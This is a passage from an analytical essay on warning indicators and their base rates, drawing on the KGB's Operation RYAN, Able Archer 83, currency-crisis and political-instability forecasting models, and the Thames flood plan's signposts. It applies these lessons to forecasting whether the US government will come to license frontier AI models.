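Analysts like necessary conditions because finding one unmet can rule out an entire hypothesis. Physical conditions are reliable, since an army cannot fire shells it does not have, but conditions based on what an adversary would think sensible are much less so. The adversary may settle for a smaller aim or find a substitute for the means it lacks, and Sadat did both.

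A similar premise in AI policy is that the US government cannot license frontier models until Congress passes a law. The courts may well agree, but the June export order and the staged release of GPT-5.6 gave officials a say over models without a new law. The absence of a bill is therefore weak evidence that officials will not gain control over releases. Anyone relying on this premise should note how old the evidence for it is and which events would show it to be out of date.

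### What the KGB told its officers to count

In Operation RYAN, Soviet intelligence made the opposite mistake and treated ordinary events as signs of war. Yuri Andropov, chairman of the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, launched the operation in May 1981 to detect American preparations for a surprise nuclear first strike. Its name abbreviates the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Many senior Soviet commanders had lived through the German surprise attack of 1941, and they expected the United States to have new missiles in Europe by the end of 1983 that could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

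Soviet officers would have preferred to steal documents containing the plan of attack. The KGB's Lev Shapkin told East German colleagues to use the list of indicators where they could not get such documents, according to a record of the talks in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. On February 17, 1983, KGB headquarters ordered its residencies, or stations in foreign capitals, to set up a permanent watch with their entire operational staff, according to a declassified CIA study.

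Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, describe the instructions sent to KGB officers in London. The officers had to find out where British leaders would shelter, watch the people who would make a nuclear decision, and estimate how much blood was in the blood banks. They also had to look for sudden changes in the number of lit windows at night and in the price of donor blood, although the Nuclear Museum points out that Britain does not pay blood donors.

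In 1984 the KGB sent its East German allies a catalogue, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack*. Some entries would be strong evidence if anyone could observe them, such as crews fitting nuclear weapons to aircraft that were not on alert. Many others have common innocent explanations:

| Sign in the catalogue | A peaceful explanation |
|---|---|
| Many official cars are parked at the White House | A budget crisis |
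| Former presidents arrive in Washington | A state funeral |
| Officials suddenly leave a dinner together | An urgent vote in Congress |
| Radio and television appeal for blood donors | A seasonal shortage |
| The largest museums close | Repairs |
| Farmers slaughter livestock on a large scale | Drought |

The compilers warned that the museums might close "under the pretext of repair work", and so treated the peaceful explanation for a closure as part of the plot.

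By 1986 the catalogue had 292 indicators, and the Stasi, the East German security service, reported that it could cover 226 of them to some degree. The KGB had created 300 posts for the work. Schaefer and colleagues found no sign that either service had ranked the indicators, given them numerical weights or decided how many would amount to a warning.

According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, residencies had to report alarming information even if their own officers did not believe it. Headquarters, he said, became alarmed by the reports it had asked for and demanded more. Markus Wolf, head of East German foreign intelligence, thought the work was a waste of time but did it anyway.

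The monthly reports of the late 1980s contain many such sightings. One, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, records that Turkish members of parliament gave blood on a "Day of the Blood Donor". It also lists a West German order for earlier warning of a surprise attack, so the KGB counted West German fear of the Soviet Union as a possible sign of aggression. Another report in the archive lists scheduled siren tests in France and West Germany, and a check that found hepatitis viruses in about 5 percent of American blood reserves.

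KGB analysts could interpret the intelligence they collected sensibly. In February 1987 they attributed a rise in NATO activity mostly to preparations for an exercise (KGB, 1987). But the KGB was still routinely compiling such reports in April 1989, as the Cold War was ending.

### How near Able Archer came to war

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. Its nuclear phase took place between November 7 and 11, 1983, about ten weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Gordievsky later claimed that on November 8 or 9 KGB headquarters sent urgent telegrams about an alert at American bases and suggested that the alert might be the start of a countdown to a first strike.

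In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House, completed a secret review of the war scare. The board drew on more than 75 interviews, according to the National Security Archive (2025), the research institute that won the review's release. The board had little doubt that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, and it thought some of their forces had prepared to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. It concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations on "a hair trigger". It also criticized American analysts for assuming that because they knew their own country would not start a war, the Kremlin must know it too.

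Some of the strongest evidence came from Leonard Perroots, who was an intelligence chief with the US Air Force in Europe during the exercise. He recalled that the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on an alert that included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Perroots advised against raising American readiness in response, and the board commended him for it. The exercise also had new features that could have attracted Soviet attention. A British report of March 1984 mentions changed message formats and a simulated move from normal readiness through each stage of alert.

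Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that none of this brought the world close to war. He found that East German officers knew the scenario in advance and expected only an exercise. A Czechoslovak intelligence report covered Able Archer in barely a page. The Warsaw Pact ended its alert on November 9, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use. A frightened government would have kept its forces ready. Miles traces much of the case for a near miss to Gordievsky's recollections, which later writers repeated, citing one another.

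Miles also found no sign that the Politburo, the Soviet leadership committee that would have had to approve a pre-emptive strike, discussed the exercise. Its next meeting, on November 15, dealt only with domestic business. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, so it would probably have done the same if its members had feared a nuclear attack, although a lack of records is not always strong evidence.

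The sceptical case also has gaps. The KGB's archives remain closed, and many of the former Soviet officials who denied any panic spoke decades later and had reason to make themselves look calm. Perroots's account of the 4th Air Army became public only in 2021, after Miles's article, in an official US history from which the State Department has since deleted it. Miles attributes the Soviet alerts to the November 7 holiday and the usual response to large NATO exercises. This plausibly explains most of the alerts, but less obviously explains the preparation of nuclear weapons for immediate use.

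The two sides are partly describing different people. Soviet leaders were probably not close to ordering a strike, while some air units may well have been preparing for one. If so, the main danger was that an American commander would see those preparations and match them.

Miles also argues that RYAN could not have caused a panic because it was still a research project in 1983. The planned computer system and the final catalogue were still at that stage, but the February order had already set officers to work. Soviet leaders also had better sources than the catalogue. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, saw no preparations for war, and Soviet officers listened to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognize a real order. Fischer (1997), in a study for the CIA, judged the Soviet fears largely genuine. Later, after reading the East German files, he wrote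 that the Soviets were nervous but not terrified.

### When a list can only confirm

A long list of indicators will almost always seem to confirm a hypothesis if every entry counts in its favor and nobody knows how often the entries occur in normal times. Suppose each of the 226 indicators that the Stasi could cover had a 5 percent chance of appearing in a peaceful month, independently of the others. Watchers would find about eleven signs of war in an average peaceful month, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 100,000. Adding indicators would make the evidence for an attack look stronger even though an attack was no more likely.

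An analyst who knew the normal count could use the same list to lower the estimated chance of an attack as well as raise it. If an impending attack raised each indicator's chance of appearing to 20 percent, about 45 signs should appear beforehand, and a month with eleven would be good evidence that no attack was coming. The analyst would have to allow for signs that the attacker could hide and for several signs with the same cause.

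Someone convinced that Washington was about to take over the AI companies could easily repeat RYAN's mistake by counting routine events as warning signs. Officials meet chief executives, sign defence contracts and give speeches about national security nearly every week. To test the idea, a list of indicators would also need events that are less likely if a takeover is coming, such as a long contract that leaves a company's owners fully in charge.

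Israeli analysts in 1973 treated unusual evidence as routine, while KGB officers had to report routine evidence as unusual. Neither the Israeli nor the Soviet analysts worked out how often they would see the same evidence if no attack was planned.

### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the loss of trust that follows false alarms and makes people less willing to act on the next warning. It is partly reasonable, because if a source predicts an attack in May and none comes, its warning in October deserves somewhat less weight. People go wrong when they conclude that acting on the earlier warning was a mistake.

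Suppose being caught unprepared would do fifty times as much harm as a mobilization that prevents that harm. A government should then mobilize whenever it thinks an attack is more than 2 percent likely. At that threshold, about forty-nine of every fifty mobilizations will not be followed by an attack. The government's citizens will see those forty-nine as expensive mistakes, even though the decisions were sound. Some of the mobilizations may have prevented an attack, because an attacker who sees his target mobilize may call it off.

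Less expensive responses make false alarms easier to bear, which is a good argument for the partial mobilization the Agranat Commission thought Elazar should have recommended. But the harm from some false alarms goes far beyond money. In 1984 Shapkin and Wolf discussed how to avoid being deceived by faulty indicators. If the Soviet government had believed a false warning from such indicators, it might have launched its missiles first. A simple rule of acting on weak warnings therefore can't be right for both Israel's reserves and nuclear weapons.

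### Are intelligence failures inevitable?

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. He thought most of the major ones come from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and far fewer from analysts missing relevant facts. He saw the usual reforms as impractical or as trading one problem for another. For example, analysts who always plan for the worst case will raise more false alarms, and people learn to ignore a devil's advocate whose job is to disagree.

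The Israeli case supports only part of Betts's argument. The analysts found the relevant facts, as Betts would expect, but the Agranat Commission blamed mainly the analysts for misreading them. Elazar and the ministers had no other assessment to consult, because only military intelligence evaluated reports for the government. Israel later set up research staffs outside military intelligence and a devil's advocate unit within it. Hamas still surprised Israel in October 2023, as Betts would have predicted, although one failure cannot show how many others those reforms prevented.

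Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, finds a paradox in Betts's claims that accurate signals are always present before a major failure and that failures are inevitable. The claims are easier to reconcile given how many inaccurate signals arrive at the same time. An investigator who knows that the attack happened can pick out the accurate reports much more easily than an officer who has to choose among them beforehand.

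Betts's conclusion is also easy to overstate. Even if some failures are inevitable, any particular failure may not have been, and analysts may still be able to make failures rarer. The editors of War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, introduced an interview with Betts by noting that successes are far more common than failures and attract less attention. The American warning about Ukraine in 2022 was one such success.

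If warnings will sometimes fail, governments should avoid plans that work only when a warning arrives. Israel's worst mistake in 1973 may have been that Zeira promised timely warning and the army built its defence on that promise. A detailed plan for regular troops to hold both fronts until the reserves arrived would have been useful even if the analysts were wrong.

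## Indicators scored by statistics: currency crises and political instability

Economists who study currency crises can count how often a warning sign appeared before a crisis and how often it appeared when no crisis followed, which the Israeli and Soviet analysts did not do. In a currency crisis, investors sell a country's money faster than its central bank can support the exchange rate, and the currency falls sharply or the bank uses up its foreign reserves. One sample of 23 countries contains about 70 such crises between 1970 and early 1995. Governments publish figures on trade, credit and reserves in good years as well as bad ones, which makes both counts possible.

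### The signals method

The best-known way to score indicators statistically is the signals method, which Reinhart, Kaminsky and Lizondo proposed in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998). For each country and month, they combined the fall in the currency and the loss of reserves into one index, and they counted a crisis when the index rose more than three standard deviations above its average. They then set a threshold for each of 15 candidate variables, such as export growth and the growth of bank credit. A month in which a variable crosses its threshold counts as a signal, and the signal is good if a crisis follows within 24 months.

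The threshold is a percentile of the country's own history. If the threshold for credit growth is the 80th percentile, credit growth gives a signal in any month when it is in the top 20 percent of that country's observations. The percentile is the same for every country, but the growth rate at that percentile may be far higher in Brazil than in Denmark.

Every month then falls into one of four cells:

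| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

The researchers choose the threshold that gives the lowest noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B / (B + D)] ÷ [A / (A + C)]

The noise-to-signal ratio is the share of quiet months with a false signal divided by the share of pre-crisis months with a good one. It is the inverse of the signal's likelihood ratio, so a value of 0.25 means that a signal is four times as likely before a crisis as in quiet times. At a ratio of 1, the variable does not help predict crises, and above 1, a crisis is less likely after a signal than without one.

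The ratio does not account for how many crises a variable misses. Suppose a threshold is so strict that a variable crosses it only once in 25 years, the month before a crisis. The variable's noise-to-signal ratio is zero, a perfect score, even though it missed every other crisis.

Kaminsky later combined the variables into one measure by adding up each month's signals, weighted by the inverse of their noise-to-signal ratios, and then checked how often a crisis had followed each total. Bayes' rule instead multiplies likelihood ratios, which amounts to adding their logarithms. If one variable has a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.25 and another has a ratio of 0.93, which makes it nearly useless, Kaminsky's weights give the second about a quarter of the influence of the first, while Bayes' rule gives it about a twentieth. Checking the totals against past crises corrects the overall level of the probabilities,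 but the weak variables still add noise.

### The test of 1997

A model can fit the crises used to build it (in-sample success) and still fail to predict the next one. An out-of-sample test uses events that played no part in the model's design. The Asian crisis, which began in Thailand in July 1997, made such a test possible. Berg and Pattillo's *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (1999) examined how useful three models published before the crisis would have been in late 1996.

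To make the test fair, Berg and Pattillo used only what a forecaster could have known in April 1997. They set the thresholds on data up to April 1995, because the 24-month period for judging whether a later signal was good or false had not yet ended.

Some of the original results had proved fragile even before the test. Reinhart and colleagues had found 12 useful variables, but Berg and Pattillo found only eight when they repeated the work on the same 20 countries. They could not reproduce 14 of the 76 crisis dates, and seemingly small revisions to the published statistics changed the results substantially. Output and equity prices had been among the best performers in the original study, but both had ratios above 1 in Berg and Pattillo's own sample of 23 countries.

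They then applied the combined measure to those 23 countries for the 20 months from May 1995, or 460 country-months. A crisis followed within 24 months in 122 of them. With the alarm set to go off when the estimated probability of a crisis was above 50 percent, there were six alarms. Five were right, but 117 of the 122 pre-crisis months had no alarm. Lowering the cutoff to 25 percent produced 83 alarms, 31 right and 52 false.

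The model missed three-quarters of the pre-crisis months. A crisis followed 37 percent of its alarms, compared with 24 percent of the months without an alarm. The likelihood ratio of an alarm was about 1.7, whereas the best single variable, the deviation of the real exchange rate from its trend, had reached 4 in-sample.

The model's results for individual countries could have misled an investor. Throughout 1996 it put the risk of a crisis above 30 percent for Brazil and the Philippines and below 17 percent for Thailand and Indonesia. Thailand ranked sixteenth of the 23 countries by predicted risk but had the worst crisis. Even so, the predicted ranking explained 28 percent of the variation in the actual one, and Berg and Pattillo concluded that the model was better than guesswork. It isn't clear that anyone had a better method, since Moody's did not downgrade most of the Asian countries until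 the crisis was under way.

The other two models did no better than guesswork. One, by Sachs, Tornell and Velasco, had seven coefficients fitted to 20 countries and explained 69 percent of the variation in how badly those countries suffered after Mexico's 1994 crisis. The most successful version that Berg and Pattillo tried explained 5 percent of the variation in 1997. Tornell then modified the model and showed that the new version, estimated on the Mexican crisis alone, predicted the Asian one well. But he had made the changes after seeing what happened in 1997, so his test was out-of-sample only in a formal sense. When other researchers tried the new version on 1998, it performed poorly.

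Edison later extended the signals method in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* and found that it anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well but had several weaknesses. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* lists a high rate of false alarms and an inability to predict exact timing among the shortcomings of such systems. In a 2010 NBER working paper, Frankel and Saravelos reviewed more than eighty earlier papers and found that central bank reserves and past movements in the real exchange rate had been the most useful indicators across countries and crises.

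Berg and Pattillo also questioned the use of thresholds. A model that used the variables' actual values generally produced better forecasts from the same data, and they found little evidence that crossing any particular threshold mattered much. An official may need a threshold to act, but an analyst who records only whether a variable has crossed it loses information.

### Forecasting political instability

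Wars and coups are harder to count than devaluations, and much rarer. The Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the CIA, built the most influential statistical model of them, which Goldstone, Bates and colleagues published in 2010 in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. The paper covers three kinds of event: civil wars; genocides and similar mass killings; and "adverse regime changes", mostly sudden shifts from democracy towards authoritarian rule. Between 1955 and 2003, 141 episodes began in about 7,500 country-years, a rate of only 1.9 percent.

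The political instability model uses a method that medical researchers use for uncommon diseases. Instead of covering every country-year, it compares each onset of instability with three randomly chosen controls, which are stable countries from the same region in the same period. For an African country where instability began in 1969, the controls were three African countries that had been stable from 1965 to 1971, and the comparison used data on all four from 1967. The two-year gap gives the model its lead time. Choosing controls from the same region stops it from merely learning that instability was more common in Africa than in North America.

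This left 117 onsets and 351 controls. The group tried a large number of variables and complicated methods, including neural networks, and expected to need many of them. They ended with four variables:

- the type of political regime, in five categories,
- infant mortality, compared with the world average,
- whether at least four neighbouring countries had armed conflicts, and
- whether the state discriminated severely against a minority.

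Regime type mattered most. The odds of instability were about 37 times as high in a partial democracy split into hostile factions as in a full autocracy. Full democracies were not significantly riskier than autocracies. Infant mortality can be a good indicator even though it is presumably a symptom of poverty and weak government. Fixed features such as mountains are less useful for warning because they don't change before a war.

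To turn the model's scores into predictions, Goldstone and colleagues chose the cut-off at which the model misclassified equal proportions of onsets and controls. It classified about 82 percent of each group correctly. With data from four years before the onset, accuracy was still about 75 percent.

The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the regime data count some low-level violence, such as voter intimidation, as evidence of factionalism. If so, the model would partly be predicting violence from violence. Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of protest and violence, and the effect of regime type hardly changed. That is a good reply, but the same problem can arise with any list of indicators, so anyone writing one should check that no indicator is a small instance of the outcome.

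For a harder test, the group re-estimated the model on data up to 1994 and forecast 1995, then added one year of data at a time to forecast each following year through 2004. They flagged the fifth of countries with the highest scores. Instability began in 21 countries over the decade, and 18 of them had been flagged two years earlier.

The test was less strict than Berg and Pattillo's, because Goldstone and colleagues chose their four variables knowing most of that decade's events. Only the coefficients were estimated without data from the test period. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model's predictive power peaked in 1995–2004, the period of the test, and was relatively poor in later years. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies that the model rated fairly safe, did not fully account for the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues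 conclude that the causes of instability change over time. The chosen variables may also have suited that decade by luck, and the decline alone doesn't show how much each explanation contributed.

Forecasters of armed conflict have since begun to test their methods on events that have not yet happened. The Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. In its 2020–21 competition, fifteen teams forecast changes in violence, including for months still in the future. The organisers concluded that the best approach would combine ideas from many teams, and that forecasters needed new ways of scoring to recognise real improvements. Most places see no change in violence in most months, so always forecasting no change gives a small average error. A second competition, in 2023–24, asked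 teams for a range of possible death tolls with probabilities instead of a single number.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

The instability model classified more than 80 percent of cases correctly, but instability began in 18 (about 7 percent) of the 251 country-years it flagged between 1995 and 2004.

Suppose instability begins in 2 percent of country-years, and a model catches 80 percent of the onsets but also flags 20 percent of the quiet years. In 1,000 country-years, the model catches 16 of the 20 onsets and flags 196 of the 980 quiet years. So 16 of its 212 alarms are right, or about 7.5 percent. In odds form, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 49 by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives posterior odds of 4 to 49.

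For half of the alarms to be right, the likelihood ratio would have to be 49, so a model that caught 80 percent of onsets could flag only about 1.6 percent of years without one. No political forecasts made two years ahead have come close to that accuracy.

Accuracy is therefore a poor measure for rare events. Results also depend on which cases a researcher counts. In the matched samples, which were built so that a quarter of the cases were onsets, 87 percent of the country-years with scores in the top tenth went on to instability. Among all the world's eligible countries in 1995–2004, the top tenth contained about 125 country-years and 14 onsets, a rate of roughly 11 percent.

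The tests of the currency model and the instability model can be compared directly:

| | Currency crises, from May 1995 | Political instability, 1995–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 27% | 1.7% |
| Share of pre-event periods with an alarm | 25% | 86% |
| Share of quiet periods with an alarm | 15% | 19% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 37% | 7% |

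The instability model was much better at telling dangerous cases from safe ones, but a far smaller share of its alarms were right because instability had a lower base rate. An analyst who judges a warning system by the share of its alarms that come true will prefer the weaker model.

The instability model can still be useful even though a low share of its alarms are correct. In the round-number example, the risk in an unflagged country is about 0.5 percent, so a government with few analysts can reasonably assign them to the flagged fifth. Some of the false alarms were also just early, since almost half of the countries that entered the highest tenth of risk were estimated to become unstable within five years. This is consistent with the other figures, because an 11 percent annual risk gives a cumulative risk of about 44 percent over five years.

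### A good record that failed

The false recession alarm of 2022 shows that an indicator with a respectable record can mislead. When The Conference Board (2022) called a recession likely that July, its leading index had fallen for four months, pulled down by consumer pessimism, falling share prices, a softer job market and weaker manufacturing orders. But its separate index of current conditions had risen in June.

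The leading index fell in January 2024 for the 23rd month in a row, according to Reuters' *Leading economic index no longer signals US recession* (2024). MarketWatch's *Leading index for U.S. economy posts first increase in two years* (2024) reported that it had stayed negative for longer only in 1973–75 and 2007–09, and that the economy fell into recession both times. The index was still falling when The Conference Board (2024) withdrew its recession signal that February, but the decline was less widespread, with six of the ten components making positive contributions over the previous six months.

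MarketWatch noted that the economy had not followed its normal patterns since the pandemic. That is a plausible explanation, but in 2022 a user of the index could not have known whether the pandemic had changed what the index meant or whether the recession was late.

The United States has had only nine recessions since 1960, so even a perfect record of predicting them rests on very few events. An index whose signals are right only three times in four would still have about a one in ten chance of getting its first eight right. When an index's ninth signal fails after eight successes, economists can't easily tell whether the index has stopped working or was never as reliable as it seemed.

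### A handful of companies and no long series

An analyst of AI governance has far less data than any of these researchers. Perhaps half a dozen companies in the United States build frontier models, and the three changes of interest have hardly any precedents there. The US Institute of Peace (USIP) explains that models of instability are built from several decades of data and supplement expert judgment. An analyst of AI governance doesn't have decades of data and so has to rely mostly on judgment.

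Counting each company in each month as a separate observation would add little information. Six companies over two years make 144 company-months, but one White House decision can affect all six. The currency data have the same weakness. Berg and Pattillo's 460 country-months contain far less information than 460 independent cases would, because consecutive months before the same crisis are hardly separate evidence.

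Searching a few cases for patterns is likely to mislead. Suppose three government measures have grown into lasting regimes, and an analyst tests 15 indicators against them, the number that Reinhart and colleagues started with. If none of the indicators has any predictive value and each appears half the time whatever happens, each has a one-in-eight chance of appearing before all three measures, and there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. The analyst will probably find a worthless indicator with a perfect record. Earlier controls on other industries can add some cases, but not enough to remove this problem.

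Much of this discipline carries over to AI governance. The signals method defines the event and the time limit in advance and requires a record of the quiet months, which the KGB's watchers never kept. Comparing a country with its own past, as the percentile thresholds do, makes sense for governments too, since an amount of contact between officials and AI companies that is routine in Washington might be extraordinary in London. Berg and Pattillo credit the economist Joseph Stiglitz with the analogy of a doctor looking for illness, who may ask whether a patient has lost weight without comparing the patient to a standard chart.

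Matching also works on a small scale. An analyst who believes that a certain kind of order leads to licensing should find similar orders from the same country and period that did not, and check whether they also showed the supposed sign. Looking only at the orders that became permanent would repeat the mistake of studying patients without a healthy comparison group.

The quiet months also let an analyst measure the denominator of the likelihood ratio before any change of regime has occurred. Suppose a certain kind of official notice appeared in 2 of 24 quiet months, or about 8 percent. If the analyst guesses that it would appear in half of the months before licensing, the likelihood ratio is about 6. However, with a 24-month window, the analyst cannot tell whether a month in the summer of 2026 was quiet until the summer of 2028. The months of 2023 and 2024 are old enough to classify, but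 they belong to a different administration.

Predicting who is exposed may also be easier than predicting when something will happen. The currency model had some success in ranking countries by the severity of their crises, even though most of its alarms were false. A ranking of AI companies might use their dependence on government contracts, the sensitivity of their models' abilities and their relations with officials. Anthropic would have been near the top by the spring of 2026, although this judgment is made in hindsight. To test the ranking, the analyst must record it with a date, leave it unchanged and score it only on later events.

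Publishing such a list could change what happens. Berg and Pattillo point out that a warning system may stop working once people know about it, because governments react to its signals and avoid the crisis. They add that if investors all focus on one variable, they may cause a crisis that would not otherwise have occurred. Similarly, if companies believed that a published indicator meant compulsory approval was close, they might start asking officials for permission before every release, and the warning would have helped create the de facto licensing that the analysts predicted.

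## Signposts tied to decisions: Assumption-Based Planning and the Thames flood plan

Economists judge a warning sign by how often a crisis follows it, but planners care more about whether it leaves them enough time to change a plan. Planners call such a sign a signpost, an indicator that one of a plan's assumptions is failing or that a scenario is unfolding, and they try to tie each one to a particular decision.

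### Shell and the oil shock of 1973

Scenario planners write several plausible accounts of the future instead of one forecast. Pierre Wack and Ted Newland made the practice famous at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s. Wack (1985) wrote in *Scenarios* that forecasting had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that its errors had since become more frequent and occasionally enormous.

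In some of Shell's scenarios, oil-exporting countries held back production and forced up prices. In October 1973, after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, Arab producers cut their output, and by January the price of crude oil had roughly quadrupled. Shell's planners had understood why exporters might do this, but they did not foresee the war and expected the crunch around 1975, when a price agreement was due for renewal.

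*Four decades of business scenarios* (Millett, 2013) says this success at first seemed to offer organisations a chance to bet on the future before it happened. A history of the Shell team in the Harvard Business Review (2013) more modestly says that Wack and Newland had "to some extent" envisioned the decade's crises, but that their method was never really about prediction. That view is easier to defend, because several scenarios are more likely to include the truth than one forecast, and nobody can score them unless the planners say beforehand how likely each one is. A manager with four scenarios still has to find out which one is coming true and by what date to act.

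### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND, an American research organisation, developed a more systematic method for the US Army. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a book by James Dewar, starts from the observation that many unwelcome surprises come from an assumption that leaders had forgotten they were making. The method has five steps:

1. List the assumptions behind a plan, including those its owners no longer notice.
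2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would need major changes without it, and vulnerable if some plausible event could break it during the life of the plan.
3. Define signposts that would show each of these assumptions starting to fail.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make the assumption less likely to fail.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

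The Israeli army's 1973 plan illustrates these steps. It assumed timely warning of an attack. That assumption was load-bearing because the army's defence depended on the reserves, and vulnerable because an exercise could hide an attack. A useful signpost would have been any Egyptian exercise that put an attacking force on the canal before Israeli analysts could tell what it was for. Keeping the secret listening devices switched on would have been a shaping action, and drawing up the missing plan for regular troops to fight without the reserves would have been a hedging action.

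Planners using the method can still rate an assumption incorrectly. Israel's analysts would probably have called theirs solid, though they would at least have had to write down what could break it. In *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, a late chapter of the book, Dewar describes the method's niche as relatively narrow, a way to test and improve a plan that already exists.

### The Thames plan and its indicators

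The plan for protecting London from tidal flooding is one of the best-documented uses of signposts. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, began operating in 1982. Its operators close the gates when forecasters expect a dangerously high tide. Together with several smaller barriers and 330 kilometres of walls and embankments, it protects 1.42 million people.

As seas rise, storm tides downstream of the barrier will eventually be too high for the walls and the barrier itself. Upstream, ordinary high tides will reach the tops of the walls more often, so the Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, will have to close the gates more often. Frequent closures wear the machinery and leave less time to maintain it, and the agency has set the limit at an average of 50 a year.

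The Agency could have built a much bigger system at once. In the Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012), it rejected this as expensive and environmentally damaging, and warned of a "white elephant" if the risk rose more slowly than predicted. It decided to improve the existing defences, monitor ten indicators and put off the largest choice until it knew more. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) gives the readings after almost ten years, including these:

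| Indicator | Reading | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level at Southend | Rose 3.6 mm a year in 1990–2018, against 1.4 mm a year in 1911–2018 | Dates for raising walls |
| Barrier closures | No statistically significant increase | Date for raising upstream walls |
| River flows | Up in 93 percent of the 30-year series, possibly by chance | Flood modelling |
| Condition of walls and embankments | 97.5 percent met their target condition, down from 98.6 percent | Maintenance |
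| People in the area | Up 14 percent since 2009 | Level of protection for each district |

The Agency called its ten indicators "triggers for change", but the term fits some of them poorly. A trigger is a value at which someone takes a decision agreed in advance, and it is hard to imagine a level of the tenth indicator, "public attitudes to flood risk", that would oblige anyone to build a flood wall.

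### Setting the trigger back from the threshold

Other indicators have an exact threshold, the value at which the existing defences stop being good enough. According to Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), the threshold for the first raising of the downstream walls is reached when the water level with a 0.1 percent chance of occurring in any year at Southend passes 5.24 metres above the zero used for heights on British maps.

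An agency that waits for the threshold before it acts will be late by however long the work takes. It therefore has to place the trigger earlier:

trigger value = threshold − (expected rate of change × lead time)

A signpost is useful only if its warning comes at least one lead time ahead, meaning the years that planners and builders need. Suppose a new barrier takes 30 years from decision to operation, and the indicator is sea level at Southend. At the average rate since 1911, the sea would rise about 4 centimetres in that time, so the trigger would be set 4 centimetres below the threshold. At the rate since 1990, the gap would be 11 centimetres. The highest official projection, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, averages a little over 10 millimetres a year and implies a gap of about 31 centimetres. If the sea rose at that speed, a trigger based on the average since 1911 would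 give planners only four years' warning.

*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, a paper on the Thames plan, illustrates a remedy. Its graph extends the recorded values towards the threshold, with a band of uncertainty around the best estimate, and bases the decision date on the early edge of the band. Deciding too early may waste money, but leaving London exposed for decades would be worse.

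Planners also need to base a trigger on an indicator that doesn't vary too much from year to year. The limit is expressed in closures, but the yearly count is erratic. Only three years up to 2020 had more than ten closures, and one of them, 2013–14, had 50, when tidal surges coincided with river floods. A rule to act the first time closures reached 50 would have been triggered that winter. The Agency instead uses the average height of spring tides, the highest regular tides, to predict when closures will reach the limit.

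### What the reviews changed

The Agency checks the indicators every five years and revises the whole plan at least every ten. It keeps the heights to which the walls must rise and changes only the dates. Its first full revision, in 2023, made these changes, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*:

| Decision | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
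| Choose the successor to the present barrier system | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Have the successor working | By 2070 | By 2070 |
| Finish raising upstream walls | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Finish raising downstream walls | By 2040 | By 2040 |
| Time to plan the downstream walls | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |

The upstream date moved because the Agency adopted a higher projection of sea level and found that spring tides already started from a higher level than it had thought. Its estimates of when the barrier and the downstream walls would become inadequate did not change, but it had underestimated how long such works take to plan and approve. On the new figures, planning for the downstream walls had to begin between 2025 and 2030, even if construction took no time.

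The history of the first barrier suggests that decisions take up much of the lead time. A catastrophic flood in 1953 created the pressure to build it, but officials chose the site only in the late 1960s, work began in 1974 and the Queen opened it in 1984. In PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke cites the 31 years from flood to opening and says she would be more comfortable with a decision before 2040. Her comparison is a little harsh, since she counts from the disaster and the Agency counts from the choice of an option. The first barrier opened only about fifteen years after officials chose its site.

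But the Agency may have less time than its published dates imply. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior Agency officials thought the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its operators were using it more than expected. A replacement could take up to 30 years to build (Rosanes, *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*). If it takes the full 30 years, the decision is due between 2020 and 2030, and the earliest of those dates has already passed. On the record, the Agency has said only that it is "actively assessing options" (The Greenwich Wire, 2026).

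### Adaptive pathways

Planners call this approach adaptive pathways. Marjolijn Haasnoot, a Dutch water researcher, and her colleagues gave it a widely used general form in 2013. They first identify the condition under which each measure will stop working, then draw the measures as lines on a diagram like an underground map, with stations where planners can switch lines.

The Thames plan follows a single path until 2070, and the Environment Agency does not yet need to know which climate scenario is right. The path then branches into seven options, including upgrading the present barrier, adding flood storage areas, and building a new barrier further downstream, with or without locks for ships. Four of the seven are nearly equal in costs and benefits, according to the Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. Whichever option it picks, the Agency expects to need a barrier with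 locks by 2120.

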